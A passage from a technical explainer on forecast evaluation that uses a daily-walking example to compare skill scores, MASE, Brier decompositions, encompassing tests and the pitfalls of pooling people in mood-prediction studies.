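AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen day with a walk got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen day without one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on how the forecasts rank the days, not on the probabilities themselves. Models A and B rank the days identically, so both score 0.92, although one has real skill and the other does worse than persistence. AUC is the only one of these metrics that clearly separates Model A from persistence, but repeating yesterday's entry already scores 0.88, which would look impressive in many papers. When a study pools people, differences between them can raise AUC further.

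Correlation has a similar blind spot. Murphy (1988) split the skill score based on squared error into the correlation and two penalties, one for each kind of bias:

$$S = c^2 - \left(c - \frac{s_f}{s_x}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\bar f - \bar x}{s_x}\right)^2$$

Here $c$ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, $s_f$ and $s_x$ are their standard deviations, and $\bar f$ and $\bar x$ are their means. The reference forecast is the base rate. The second term penalizes forecasts that swing too much or too little, and the third penalizes forecasts that are too high or too low on average. For Model B, the three terms are 0.576, 0.092 and 0.013, which leaves a skill of 0.47. Persistence and the Markov forecast have the same correlation, but persistence loses 0.0625 because it swings too far, so its skill is 50% while the Markov forecast's is 56%.

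A plot can mislead in the same way. A persistence forecast appears to follow the real data closely because it is the same series shifted by one step. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that on series close to a random walk, complex models usually do the same.

The score that Peirce proposed for tornado forecasts (the share of events caught minus the share of non-events that drew a false alarm) can also improve when a model forecasts the less likely outcome. For the walker, persistence scores 0.75 and Model B scores 0.81, because forecasting "no" on warned days misses only 30 of the 800 walks while avoiding 20 of the 200 possible false alarms. Yet the person walks on 60% of warned days. Forecasting "no" raises this score whenever the chance of a walk is below the base rate of 80%.

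Taggart and Loveday (2026), in *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour*, found this pattern in a whole family of scores that give every constant forecast the same value. In their example, a forecaster who has the same beliefs about rain at nine places should, to score best, forecast 11.6 mm in the driest climate and none in the wettest. They argue that such scores test whether a forecaster can tell one occasion from another, which is different from skill, and that the best constant forecast may be a more meaningful zero point for a skill score.

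### Numerical targets

For quantities such as steps or hours of sleep, the usual counterpart is the mean absolute scaled error (MASE). Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed it as the standard measure. It is the forecast's mean absolute error on new data, divided by the mean absolute error that one-step persistence made on the training data:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{mean of } |x_t - f_t| \text{ over the test days}}{\text{mean of } |x_t - x_{t-1}| \text{ over the training days}}$$

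Here $x_t$ is the value on day $t$ and $f_t$ is the forecast for it. If someone's step count changed by 2,000 on average from one day to the next in the training data, and the forecasts miss by 1,500 on average, the MASE is 0.75.

Hyndman and Koehler designed MASE to work even when a series repeats values or reaches zero. Percentage errors divide by the observed value, so a day with no steps makes them infinite. Relative errors divide each day's error by persistence's error on the same day, which is zero whenever two consecutive values are equal, as they are on 920 of the walker's 1,000 days. MASE divides by persistence's average absolute error over the whole training record, which is zero only if the record never changes.

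A MASE below 1 is easy to misread as skill. For the sleeper in the damped persistence example, if the nights follow a bell curve, always forecasting the seven-hour average gives a MASE of 0.85, and damped persistence gives 0.81. A sleep app with a MASE of 0.83 is more accurate than persistence but less accurate than damped persistence, a formula with two numbers in it.

A MASE above 1 can also mislead, because the denominator comes from a different period than the test. If the person's average daily change in steps rises from 2,000 to 3,000 during the test, persistence itself scores 1.5, and a forecaster who scores 1.2 has beaten it. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) makes the same point about monthly data, where the denominator is the average change from the same month a year earlier. Forecasts further ahead are also harder, but the denominator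 still measures one-step changes, as in the harsh test that the social scientists mostly failed. Reporting the MASE of persistence and of the mean for the same test days and horizon solves both problems.

### When the reference depends on the outcomes being scored

The Brier score is proper, but dividing it by a reference's score can break that property. Suppose a test lasts ten days and the reference is the base rate of those same ten days. The person has walked on eight of the first nine, and the forecaster believes that the chance of a walk on the tenth is 0.8. If the person walks, the base rate is 0.9 and its Brier score is 0.09. If not, the base rate is 0.8 and its score is 0.16. The same squared error on the last day therefore costs almost twice as much skill if the person walks. The forecaster's expected loss from a forecast $p$ is proportional to

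$$0.8 \times \frac{(1-p)^2}{0.09} + 0.2 \times \frac{p^2}{0.16}$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.88$. A forecaster who wants the highest expected skill score should say 0.88 while believing 0.8. Nobody has to cheat for this to matter, because a developer who tunes a model to maximize the skill score on short tests will push its probabilities the same way.

In 1973, Murphy showed that two versions of the Brier skill score are improper. One version divides each forecast's error by the reference's error on the same day, and it can reward a lot of hedging, meaning forecasts that differ from what the forecaster believes. For example, a reference that always gives a walk a probability of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 on a day with a walk and 0.64 on a day without one. A forecaster who also believes 0.8 gets the best expected ratio by forecasting 0.98. Only a reference of 0.5 avoids this, because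 its error is 0.25 whether or not there is a walk.

The other version divides the average error by the reference's average error, as in the formula at the start of this section. It rewards hedging much less, and Murphy found it approximately proper from about 100 forecasts upward. In the last-day example, the best forecast falls from 0.88 in a ten-day test to 0.806 in a 100-day test in which 79 of the first 99 days had a walk. Over 1,000 days it is 0.8006. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call skill scores in general improper, even when the underlying score is proper.

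*Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) describes the remedy of taking the base rate from other data, so that the reference's score is a constant. For the walker, an earlier record would give a constant denominator of 0.16. If the reference's forecast were instead fixed at 0.8 and scored on the ten test days, the denominator would still depend on the outcome, because the reference would score 0.10 if the person walked on the last day and 0.16 if not. For persistence, the constant is the share of change days in the earlier record, 0.08. MASE also takes its denominator from earlier data. With either method, the zero point is wrong if the person has since become more or less steady.

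It is therefore safest to choose, tune or pay forecasters by the plain Brier score and to use the skill score to describe the result of a long test. On a long test, the choice of denominator does little to discourage honest forecasts. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, estimates the reference's base rate from the evaluation data, but it averages over a grid of locations. A month of one person's behavior has too few cases for averaging to help in the same way.

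*FutureSim*, a test of AI agents on 330 questions about news events in early 2026, avoids the problem by fixing the zero point of its score. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) define skill as one minus the sum of squared errors over the true outcome and every other outcome the agent names. An agent that abstains has an error of 1, so its skill is always 0. Goel and colleagues prove that the score is proper. Several agents scored below zero, so they would have done better to abstain. But abstaining is a weak reference, so a positive score shows only that an agent's forecasts were better than none.

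### When the reference is almost perfect

The steadier the behavior, the closer the persistence error is to zero, and dividing by a number near zero makes the skill score very sensitive to small differences in error. Suppose someone changes state on two days in 100, so persistence is wrong twice. A yes-or-no forecaster who is wrong once has a skill of 50% against persistence, and one who is wrong three times has a skill of −50%, though their error counts differ by only two days in 100.

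The formula can fail in a short test even for the walker, who is less steady. The chance of 30 consecutive days without a change is about 17%, nearly all of it from unbroken runs of walks (0.8 × 0.95³⁰). Persistence is perfect in such a month, so the skill score is minus infinity for any forecaster who allowed for some doubt and undefined for one who was also perfect.

Benchmarks that average skill over many series have to limit the ratios that become huge when the reference forecast has almost no error. *fev-bench* (2025), a collection of forecasting tasks, divides each model's error by the error of a forecast that repeats the value from the previous season. It limits every ratio to between 0.01 and 100 and then takes the geometric mean, so that a ratio of 2 on one task cancels a ratio of ½ on another. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) does the same with plain persistence as the reference. The limits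 keep the average finite, but they don't remove the distortion. If a model halves persistence's error on nine series and its ratio on the tenth is capped at 100, its skill falls from 50% to 15%, even if its errors on the tenth were tiny.

The difference between the two scores does not have this problem. Suppose the error is 0.2 for persistence and 0.1 for the forecast for one person, and 0.002 and 0.001 for another. The skill is 50% in both cases, but the differences are 0.1 and 0.001, so the first forecast removed a hundred times as much error. For the person with two changes in 100 days, the differences are plus and minus 0.01, which fairly reflects how little the two forecasters differ.

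Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* that a difference in Brier scores is harder to interpret than a percentage. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) offers one interpretation, in which the Brier score is the average regret of people who act on the forecasts, taken over every possible weighting of false alarms against misses. In its example, the base rate scores 0.16 and a model scores 0.10, so the model removes 37.5% of the regret. For the walker, whose base rate also scores 0.16, a persistence forecast would remove 50%.

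Differences also work with some scores where ratios don't. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It can be negative for numerical quantities, so Pohle and colleagues exclude it from skill scores. For yes-or-no behavior it is never negative, but a single wrong forecast made with certainty makes it infinite. The persistence forecast gives a probability of 0 or 1 every day and is wrong on 80 days, so any forecaster who avoids 0 and 1 would have a log-score skill of 100% against it. The Markov forecast is a usable reference, and Model A's skill against it is 13% on the log score, compared with 9% on the Brier score.

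A full report for Model A would then give its Brier score of 0.0635 along with the scores of both baselines. The persistence forecast scores 0.08, so Model A's score is 0.0165 lower, a skill of 21%. The Markov forecast scores 0.07, so Model A's score is 0.0065 lower, a skill of 9%.

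## Separating calibration from resolution

A skill score compares total errors, so it can't show whether a forecaster lacks information or turns good information into the wrong probabilities. Model B does worse than "same as yesterday", even though it uses the same warning sign as Model A, which beats all four references. Another of Murphy's 1973 results separates the two faults by splitting the Brier score into three parts.

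### Three parts of the Brier score

Sort the days into groups that received the same forecast. Persistence makes two groups, one for each of its forecasts (1 and 0), and Models A and B make three each. Suppose group $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ days, its forecast is $p_k$, and the behavior occurred on a share $\bar x_k$ of its days. With $\bar x$ for the base rate over all days, Murphy's identity is

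$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-\bar x_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar x_k-\bar x)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar x(1-\bar x)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, so high reliability means poor calibration, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the base rate and the observed frequency in each group of cases given the same forecast. Higher resolution improves the Brier score by lowering it. Uncertainty is the variance of the behavior, which no forecaster can change.

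With persistence, the person walks on 95% of the 800 days that got a forecast of 1 and on 20% of the 200 days that got a forecast of 0. Reliability is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.010, and resolution is 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.090. Uncertainty is 0.16, so the Brier score is 0.010 − 0.090 + 0.16 = 0.08.

| Forecast | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
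| Base rate | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Persistence | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Markov | 0 | 0.090 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Model A | 0 | 0.0965 | 0.16 | 0.0635 |
| Model B | 0.021 | 0.0965 | 0.16 | 0.0845 |

Persistence and the Markov forecast have the same resolution because both depend only on yesterday's entry. Persistence scores 0.010 worse because it states its forecasts with certainty. Models A and B also have the same resolution, so Model B scores worse only because of its reliability of 0.021. The base-rate forecast is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so good calibration alone is not evidence of skill.

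Murphy's derivation was long and involved solving several quadratic equations. Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, found a much shorter one, which compares three sets of forecasts for the same days. The issued forecasts are $p$. The recalibrated forecasts $q$ replace each issued forecast with the frequency observed in its group. The reference forecasts $r$ are the base rate every day. Their Brier scores satisfy

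$$B(p) = [B(p)-B(q)] - [B(r)-B(q)] + B(r)$$

because everything on the right cancels except $B(p)$. What remains is to show that the two brackets are reliability and resolution. If a forecaster gives the same probability $c$ to every day in group $k$, the mean squared error in that group is

$$\bar x_k(1-c)^2 + (1-\bar x_k)c^2 = (c-\bar x_k)^2 + \bar x_k(1-\bar x_k)$$

The last term is the same for every forecast, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Within the group, $B(p)-B(q)$ is therefore $(p_k-\bar x_k)^2$ and $B(r)-B(q)$ is $(\bar x-\bar x_k)^2$. Averaged over the groups, weighted by size, the first difference gives reliability and the second gives resolution. Over all groups, the base rate's score $B(r)$ is $\bar x(1-\bar x)$.

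The bracketed equation still holds if we replace the Brier score with any other score and the base rate with any other forecast. Siegert points out that this makes it easy to split almost any score, and that the base rate is often a poor reference.

### What recalibration can repair

Recalibrating Model B changes its forecasts of 0, 0.1 and 1.0 to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.973, which makes them the same as Model A's. The Brier score falls from 0.0845 to 0.0635, and the skill against the Markov forecast rises from −21% to 9%. The AUC stays at 0.92 because the forecasts keep the same order. Recalibration needs only a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

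Recalibration can't add information. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case, where an event happens 90% of the time in one kind and 10% in the other. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Of that, 0.16 comes from giving both kinds of case the same forecast, and replacing 0.5 with another number can't remove it. To do that, the forecaster has to use the inputs differently or find better ones.

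If you choose between forecasters by calibration alone, you can therefore pick the worse one. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, compared two models that forecast the next day's variance of a US stock index future between 2008 and 2022. HAR, which uses price movements within each day, had an average error score of 1.775, while GARCH, a standard model that doesn't use them, had 2.522. The difference was statistically significant. But a common calibration test strongly rejected HAR's calibration and did not reject GARCH's.

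The decomposition explains the conflict. HAR's miscalibration worsened its score by only 0.034, while its advantage in resolution was 0.78. Banking regulators judge some risk models by calibration tests, and Dimitriadis and Puke warn that such tests can label the best forecasts invalid.

Other ways of splitting the Brier score don't show how much error recalibration would remove. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (Hebling Vieira, 2026) splits it into a mismatch between the variances of forecasts and outcomes, a shortfall in their correlation, and a difference between their means. All three parts are zero for a perfect forecast. For the walker, persistence has the right mean and variance, so its whole error of 0.08 counts as a shortfall in correlation. The Markov forecast has a variance mismatch of 0.01, although it is perfectly calibrated and has a better Brier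 score. A forecast that can't be perfect should vary less than the outcomes, so a variance mismatch is not necessarily a fault.

### Resolution beyond yesterday's state

Model A's resolution of 0.0965 is about 60% of the uncertainty of 0.16. The Markov forecast has a resolution of 0.090, so about 93% of Model A's resolution was available from yesterday's entry.

Using the Markov forecast as the reference $r$ in Siegert's equation measures only the rest. Uncertainty becomes the Markov forecast's score, 0.07. Resolution becomes that score minus the recalibrated model's, 0.07 − 0.0635 = 0.0065. This is the added resolution, or resolution against a reference that already uses the person's past behavior. Reliability stays the same, because it compares the forecast only with its own recalibrated version. Persistence has an added resolution of zero, since recalibrating it gives the Markov forecast.

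Model A's added resolution also equals the mean squared difference between its forecasts and the Markov forecasts. These forecasts differ by 0.35 on the 50 warned days and by only 0.023 on the 750 unwarned days that follow a walk. The warned days are 5% of all days, but they account for 0.0061 of the 0.0065 in added resolution.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove a general version of this step for any proper score. They consider forecasters with nested information, where one has all the information another has, and more. For the walker, the levels are the base rate, yesterday's state, and yesterday's state plus the warning sign. Yesterday's state removes 0.090 of the 0.16 uncertainty, the sign removes another 0.0065, and 0.0635 remains. The same method splits the score of a single forecast. Persistence's 0.08 consists of 0.010 from miscalibration, 0.0065 from not using the sign, and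 the same 0.0635.

Siegert's example uses forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, which a US climate model issued one to three months ahead. The score is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every temperature threshold the summer might exceed. Siegert first used the distribution of all 27 summers as the reference, and then a forecast fitted to the previous summer's temperature. He calls the second reference persistence, but it is a form of damped persistence.

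| Reference | Reliability (K) | Resolution (K) | Uncertainty (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All summers | 0.0016 | 0.079 | 0.215 |
| Previous summer | 0.0016 | 0.043 | 0.179 |

Almost half of the climate model's resolution disappears, because temperatures were rising and last summer's value already reflected much of the trend. The model's skill falls from 36% to 23%. Siegert fitted the references to the same 27 summers he used for scoring and gave no margins of error, so the figures are more useful as an illustration of the method than as an estimate of the climate model's skill.

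Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, argue that the reference should always be the base rate rather than a free choice. With their recalibration method, this guarantees that resolution is never negative, which is useful because a negative resolution is hard to interpret. But a comparison with the base rate can't show what a model adds beyond yesterday's entry.

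Resolution can be negative when the Markov forecast is the reference. Suppose Model C has access to the warning sign but not to the person's record. It forecasts the frequency of walks in each group of days, 0.6 on the 50 warned days and 0.811 on the other 950. It is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.158, so its resolution against the Markov forecast is 0.07 − 0.158 = −0.088. Siegert suggests setting negative values to zero, on the grounds that the reference is then the better forecast. For Model C, a value of zero would wrongly imply that it has no useful information, because the warning sign it uses is what makes Model A better than the Markov forecast.

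### A direct test of added information

The direct test is to fit the outcome on both forecasts together and see whether the model's forecast still helps. The simplest version is a linear regression:

$$x_t = a + b\,m_t + c\,f_t + e_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the outcome on day $t$, $m_t$ is the Markov forecast, $f_t$ is the model's forecast and $e_t$ is the remaining error. If $c$ is zero, the model adds nothing to the Markov forecast, and economists say that the Markov forecast encompasses the model. The fit on the walker's 1,000 days gives these weights:

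| Model | Skill against Markov | Weight on Markov ($b$) | Weight on model ($c$) | Brier score of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 0 | 1 | 0.0635 |
| B | −21% | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.0635 |
| C | −126% | 1.03 | 1.77 | 0.0635 |

All three combinations reach Model A's score, because all three include yesterday's state and the warning sign. Adding the Markov forecast doesn't improve Model A, which already uses yesterday's entry. Models B and C score worse than the Markov forecast on their own, but adding either one to it improves its score. In each case the model's weight is more than five standard errors from zero, so 1,000 days would be enough to detect the warning sign.

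Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, compared this test for probability forecasts with two stricter forms common in economics. One forces the two weights to add up to 1, and the other fixes the first forecast's weight at 1. In their simulations, all three forms agreed when each forecast made the best use of its information, but they could disagree when a forecast used its information badly.

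Requiring the weights to add up to 1 can make a useless forecast appear to add information. In the walker example, suppose someone tests whether a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 each day adds anything to persistence. The unrestricted regression correctly gives the random number a weight of 0. If the weights have to add up to 1, the random number gets a weight of 0.16, because giving it some weight takes weight away from persistence, whose forecasts of 0 and 1 are too extreme. Leaving the weights free avoids the problem, and so does using the calibrated Markov forecast in place of persistence.

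Averaging the two forecasts does not replace fitting the weights. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that an average of calibrated forecasts is generally not calibrated. For example, the average of Model A and the Markov forecast gives a 77.5% chance of walking on warned days, but the person walks on only 60% of them.

A positive result shows that the model has information the Markov forecast lacks, but that information could be trivial. In Clements and Harvey's simulations, a forecast could pass the test even though its input had no direct effect on the outcome, because the input was correlated with something the other forecast had left out. If someone walks less on Sundays, a model that uses only the day of the week will pass the test against a Markov forecast. The regression should therefore also include anything the reference is allowed to use, such as the weekday.

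We can also check calibration separately for days after a walk and days after no walk. Model C is perfectly calibrated over all days, but on the 200 days after no walk it forecasts an 81.1% chance of a walk and the person walks 20% of the time. Dimitriadis and Puke make this kind of check possible by letting the recalibration use other variables along with the forecast. When it includes whether the person walked yesterday, Model C's reliability is 0.094 instead of 0, which is how much its score would improve if it used that information.

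### The same split in bits

The decomposition also works for the log score. Bröcker (2009), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, showed that every strictly proper score, meaning one that only the true probabilities optimize, splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. For the log score, uncertainty is the entropy of the behavior, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and resolution is the information that the forecast provides about the outcome. With logarithms to base 2, both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip.

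The walker's behavior has an entropy of 0.722 bits a day for someone who knows only the base rate. Knowing yesterday's state lowers it to 0.374 bits, and adding the warning sign lowers it further to 0.326, so yesterday's state provides 0.348 bits and the sign another 0.048. The second figure, the conditional mutual information, is the log-score version of added resolution. By this measure, 88% of Model A's information was available from yesterday's entry, compared with 93% by the Brier score. The sign counts for more under the log score, which gives more weight to the small step from 0.95 to 0.973 on unwarned days.

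Model B's log score is infinite because some of its forecasts of 1.0 and 0 were wrong. All of that penalty falls under reliability. Its resolution is still 0.396 bits, the same as Model A's, and recalibration lowers its score to 0.326 bits.

Bröcker also explains when the choice of score matters. He calls one forecast sufficient for another if someone who had only the first could imitate the second, adding randomness where needed. Model A is sufficient for the Markov forecast because you can tell from each of its three forecasts whether the person walked yesterday. A sufficient forecast has at least as much resolution as the other on every strictly proper score. Both forecasts are calibrated, so Model A will beat the Markov forecast on all of these scores. If neither forecast is sufficient for the other, the ranking may depend on the score. Sufficiency also doesn't settle the ranking if one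 forecast is badly calibrated. Model B, for example, is sufficient for the Markov forecast but scores worse.

### Estimating the parts from real records

Murphy's formula needs several days with the same forecast, but most models produce a slightly different probability every day. The usual solution is to put similar forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and treat the forecasts in each bin as equal. The results can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan plotted observed frequencies against forecast probabilities for 86 daily rain forecasts at Niamey in Niger, and the plot for one forecasting method changed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins.

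The measured reliability and resolution also depend on the method of recalibration. Siegert turned the temperature forecasts into probabilities that a summer would be warmer than the one before, which gave a Brier score of 0.139 over the 27 summers. Recalibrating with five bins gave a reliability of 0.022 and a resolution of 0.125. Recalibrating with a smooth curve (a logistic regression) gave a reliability of 0.010 and a resolution of 0.113. The forecasts were the same, but the five-bin estimate of miscalibration was more than twice the smooth-curve estimate.

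Small samples usually exaggerate resolution, because groups differ by chance even when the forecasts are worthless. If a 30-day month with 24 walks is divided at random into ten groups of three days, the measured resolution will be about 0.05 on average, half of Model A's true figure. After recalibration on the same month, the random groups would appear to have a skill of about 31% against the base rate. With ten random groups over 1,000 days, the spurious resolution falls to 0.0014, which is still more than a fifth of Model A's added resolution.

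Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, found that the standard method overestimates reliability and underestimates uncertainty, while the error in resolution can go either way. Resolution comes out too low when the event almost always or almost never happens in each group, so that chance hardly affects the groups' frequencies. No decomposition can remove the bias completely, but theirs reduces it. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) reports that the standard method also overstates how good a score recalibration could achieve. A simple precaution is to learn the recalibration on one set of days and score it on another.

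Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan avoid choosing bins with a method they call CORP. It assumes only that a higher forecast should never go with a lower frequency. The method orders the days by forecast and pools neighbors whenever the frequency falls from one to the next. Suppose a forecaster gave 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 on four days, and the person walked on the days with 0.6 and 0.9. The frequencies are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Because the frequency falls from 1 to 0 between the two middle days, the method pools them and gives each their average, 0.5. The recalibrated forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

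The procedure has no settings to choose, and its reliability and resolution are never negative. They equal Murphy's when there are few distinct forecasts and the frequencies rise with them, as they do for all the forecasts of the walker. Applied to the rain forecasts at Niamey, it gave these results:

| Forecast | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| European weather center's ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
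| Ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Extended climatology | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Statistical model | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The ensemble, which runs a leading weather model many times, scored worst of the four and worse than the base rate's 0.244. Like Model B, it had useful information but badly calibrated probabilities. With perfect recalibration it would have scored 0.200, better than the statistical model's 0.206 without recalibration, but the 0.200 is too optimistic because it was estimated from the same 86 days.

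The four-day example also shows the weakness of CORP, because it ends with two forecasts of complete certainty, each based on one day. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that the method tends to overfit in this way and recommend recalibrating with a straight line, which requires estimating only two numbers. Because the line is less flexible, it would bring Model B's score down only to 0.0678, compared with 0.0635 for full recalibration, and so understate the model's resolution by about 0.004. With a few weeks of data, that error is probably worth accepting to reduce overfitting, but with 1,000 days and three distinct forecasts it isn't.

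The straight line also makes it possible to compute standard errors for the separate parts, even when each day depends on the last. The margins of error for CORP assume that days are independent, or at least that their order doesn't matter, which is rarely true of a person's behavior. Dimitriadis and Puke used their method to compare US inflation forecasts from professional forecasters and ordinary consumers. They found that the two groups were about equally well calibrated but that the professionals had significantly more resolution. The groups' overall scores usually don't differ significantly, so comparing only those scores would usually miss this difference.

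Standard errors are hardest to get right when the true value is zero, as it is for a forecaster with no resolution or with perfect calibration. The estimate can't be negative, so it doesn't scatter evenly around zero. Dimitriadis and Puke handle this case with a separate calculation and an adjusted test, which is valid but can be too cautious. For added resolution, the weight $c$ in the regression on both forecasts is easier to test because it can be positive or negative.

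## Scoring many people at once

The walker's scores compare one person's days with each other. Most studies pool the days of many people, so a forecaster can show skill just by knowing who does something often and who rarely does it.

If fifty people do something on 95% of days and fifty others do it on 5%, with each day independent of the one before, a forecaster who gives each person their own rate every day has a Brier score of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The behavior occurs on half of all days across the group, so the base-rate forecast is 0.5, which scores 0.25. The forecaster therefore has a skill of 81%, along with an accuracy of 95% and an AUC of 0.95. But each person's forecast is the same every day, so it gives no information about which days they will do it. Within each person, the AUC is 0.5 and the skill relative to their own base rate is zero.

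The pooled variance of 0.25 has two parts. People's rates differ from the group's average by 0.45, which contributes 0.45² = 0.2025, and each person's days vary around their own rate, which contributes the other 0.0475. The forecaster removes all of the variance between people but none of the variance within them, so it has between-person skill (telling people apart) but no within-person skill (telling one person's days apart).

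Adding yesterday's state to the reference does not solve the problem if its frequencies are pooled across people. Across the 100 people, the behavior occurs on 90.5% of the days that follow a 1 and 9.5% of the days that follow a 0. The pooled autocorrelation is 0.81, even though each person's days are independent. A Markov forecast with these two frequencies scores 0.086, so the forecaster who knows only each person's rate has 45% skill against it.

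Pooling also hides real skill. If a second forecaster halves the error for every person, to 0.02375, the within-person skill is 50%, but the pooled skill rises only from 81% to 90.5%.

### Two islands with different climates

Meteorologists have the same problem when they pool places with different climates. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined a planet with two small islands where no forecast can do better than drawing temperatures at random from the island's usual range. They simulated 40,000 days for each island and scored forecasts of whether the temperature would exceed zero. The true skill was zero by design, but the Brier skill score and two other common scores rose as the islands' average temperatures moved apart.

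The usual calculation compares every forecast with a single base rate, here 0.5, which is not the actual rate on either island. If one island's average temperature is 1.645 standard deviations above zero and the other's is 1.645 below, the temperature exceeds zero on 95% of days on the first island and 5% on the second. These are the same two rates as for the 100 people, and the pooled Brier skill is again about 81%.

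In another example, Hamill and Juras showed that pooling gives places unequal weight. The event was now a temperature above 2. Forecasts for one island were worthless, and forecasts for the other had a correlation of 0.9 with the actual temperature. They used the equitable threat score, which subtracts the hits expected by chance from the number of hits, then divides by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, less the same chance hits. When temperatures varied equally on the two islands, the scores were about 0 and 0.42, and the pooled score was 0.19, close to their average. When the second island's temperatures varied three times as much, its score rose to 0.53 and the pooled score rose to 0.50. The event had become about nine times as common there, so that island supplied more than 98% of the hits. Similarly, a few people whose behavior varies a lot can determine a pooled score for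 hundreds.

The effect is also large for real forecasts. For 25 winters of rain forecasts across the contiguous United States, the pooled score was 0.415. When Hamill and Juras grouped places by how often it rained, scored each group and averaged the scores, they got about 0.28.

They recommend this kind of grouping if there are enough data. Another remedy is to choose an event that is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. For people, the event could be sleeping longer than one's own median. They also advise checking that the finished method gives the base-rate forecast a score of zero. For the 100 people, using each person's own rate as the forecast would give a score of 81%, which would show that something was wrong with the method.

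The choice of threshold matters for the second remedy. Rodríguez Rodríguez (2026), in *Exploring Daily Emotional Well-Being through Personalized Data Analysis*, counted a day as better than usual if the student's happiness was above their own mean. Most reports were at the low end of a four-point scale, so only 72 of 220 days qualified. Always forecasting "not better" would have been right 67% of the time.

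### Models that learned who people were

Research on mood and stress had the same problem. DeMasi and colleagues used models based on measures of movement, such as distance traveled, time at home and the number of places visited, and the models failed to beat a guess of each person's usual state. The data came from two public datasets. StudentLife followed students at an American university for a term, and 15 of them had enough daily stress ratings and phone locations. Friends and Family followed people at another university and their families, and 31 of them had enough ratings of stress or happiness.

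For ratings on a scale, the personal baseline was each person's average instead of their most frequent state. Models trained on one person at a time did much better than the population baseline, which makes the same guess for everyone, but not better than the personal one:

| Data and target | Personal baseline's error | Model's error | User lift | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StudentLife, stressed or not | 29.19% | 29.09% | 0.10 | 0.481 |
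| Friends and Family, happy or not | 16.51% | 18.67% | −2.17 | 0.967 |
| Friends and Family, stressed or not | 25.17% | 23.35% | 1.82 | 0.240 |
| StudentLife, stress level | 0.75 | 0.78 | −0.03 | 0.988 |
| Friends and Family, happiness level | 0.81 | 0.83 | −0.02 | 0.999 |
| Friends and Family, stress level | 1.10 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 1.000 |

User lift, the measure they proposed, is the personal baseline's error minus the model's error. Researchers compute it for each person, describe how it varies across people, and test whether its average is above zero. The smallest p-value here was 0.24.

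The last three rows make the models look slightly worse than they were. DeMasi and colleagues computed each personal average from all of the person's days, including the day being scored, while the models' predictions did not use that day. Leaving a day out of an average of $n$ days raises the error on that day by a factor of $n/(n-1)$. With 30 days, the shortest record they allowed, the increase is 3.4%, and the models' errors were 2% to 4% higher than the baseline's. The models probably did about as well as a personal average would have under the same rule, which still means the location data added nothing.

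Most of the earlier studies reviewed ignored each person's usual state, and roughly half reported a population baseline. Almost any model that can tell people apart looks good against that baseline. On some measures of mood, guessing each person's average explained over 80% of the variance in the group.

### Has practice improved?

More studies now include personal baselines, and the gains over them are small. In *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026) used heart rate, steps, activity and location to predict 19,792 ratings of negative feelings from 242 outpatients in Berlin. Personalized models did far better than models that treated everyone alike, but the best one was only marginally better than predicting each person's mean.

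Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026), in *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, separated the sources of skill more fully. They asked 133 adults how they felt five times a day for two weeks, and tested their models on each person's last four answers. For negative feelings on a seven-point scale, each person's earlier average explained 40% of the variance, with an average error of 0.66 points. A model given phone data without people's identities explained 5%. The fullest model, which combined phone data with people's identities and past answers, reduced the average error to 0.62 points, a 6% improvement. For positive feelings, the average error fell from 0.71 to 0.70 points, which was not statistically significant.

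Even the 6% may be too high, because Zhu and colleagues tried 12 combinations of time window and location data and reported the one that did best on the test answers.

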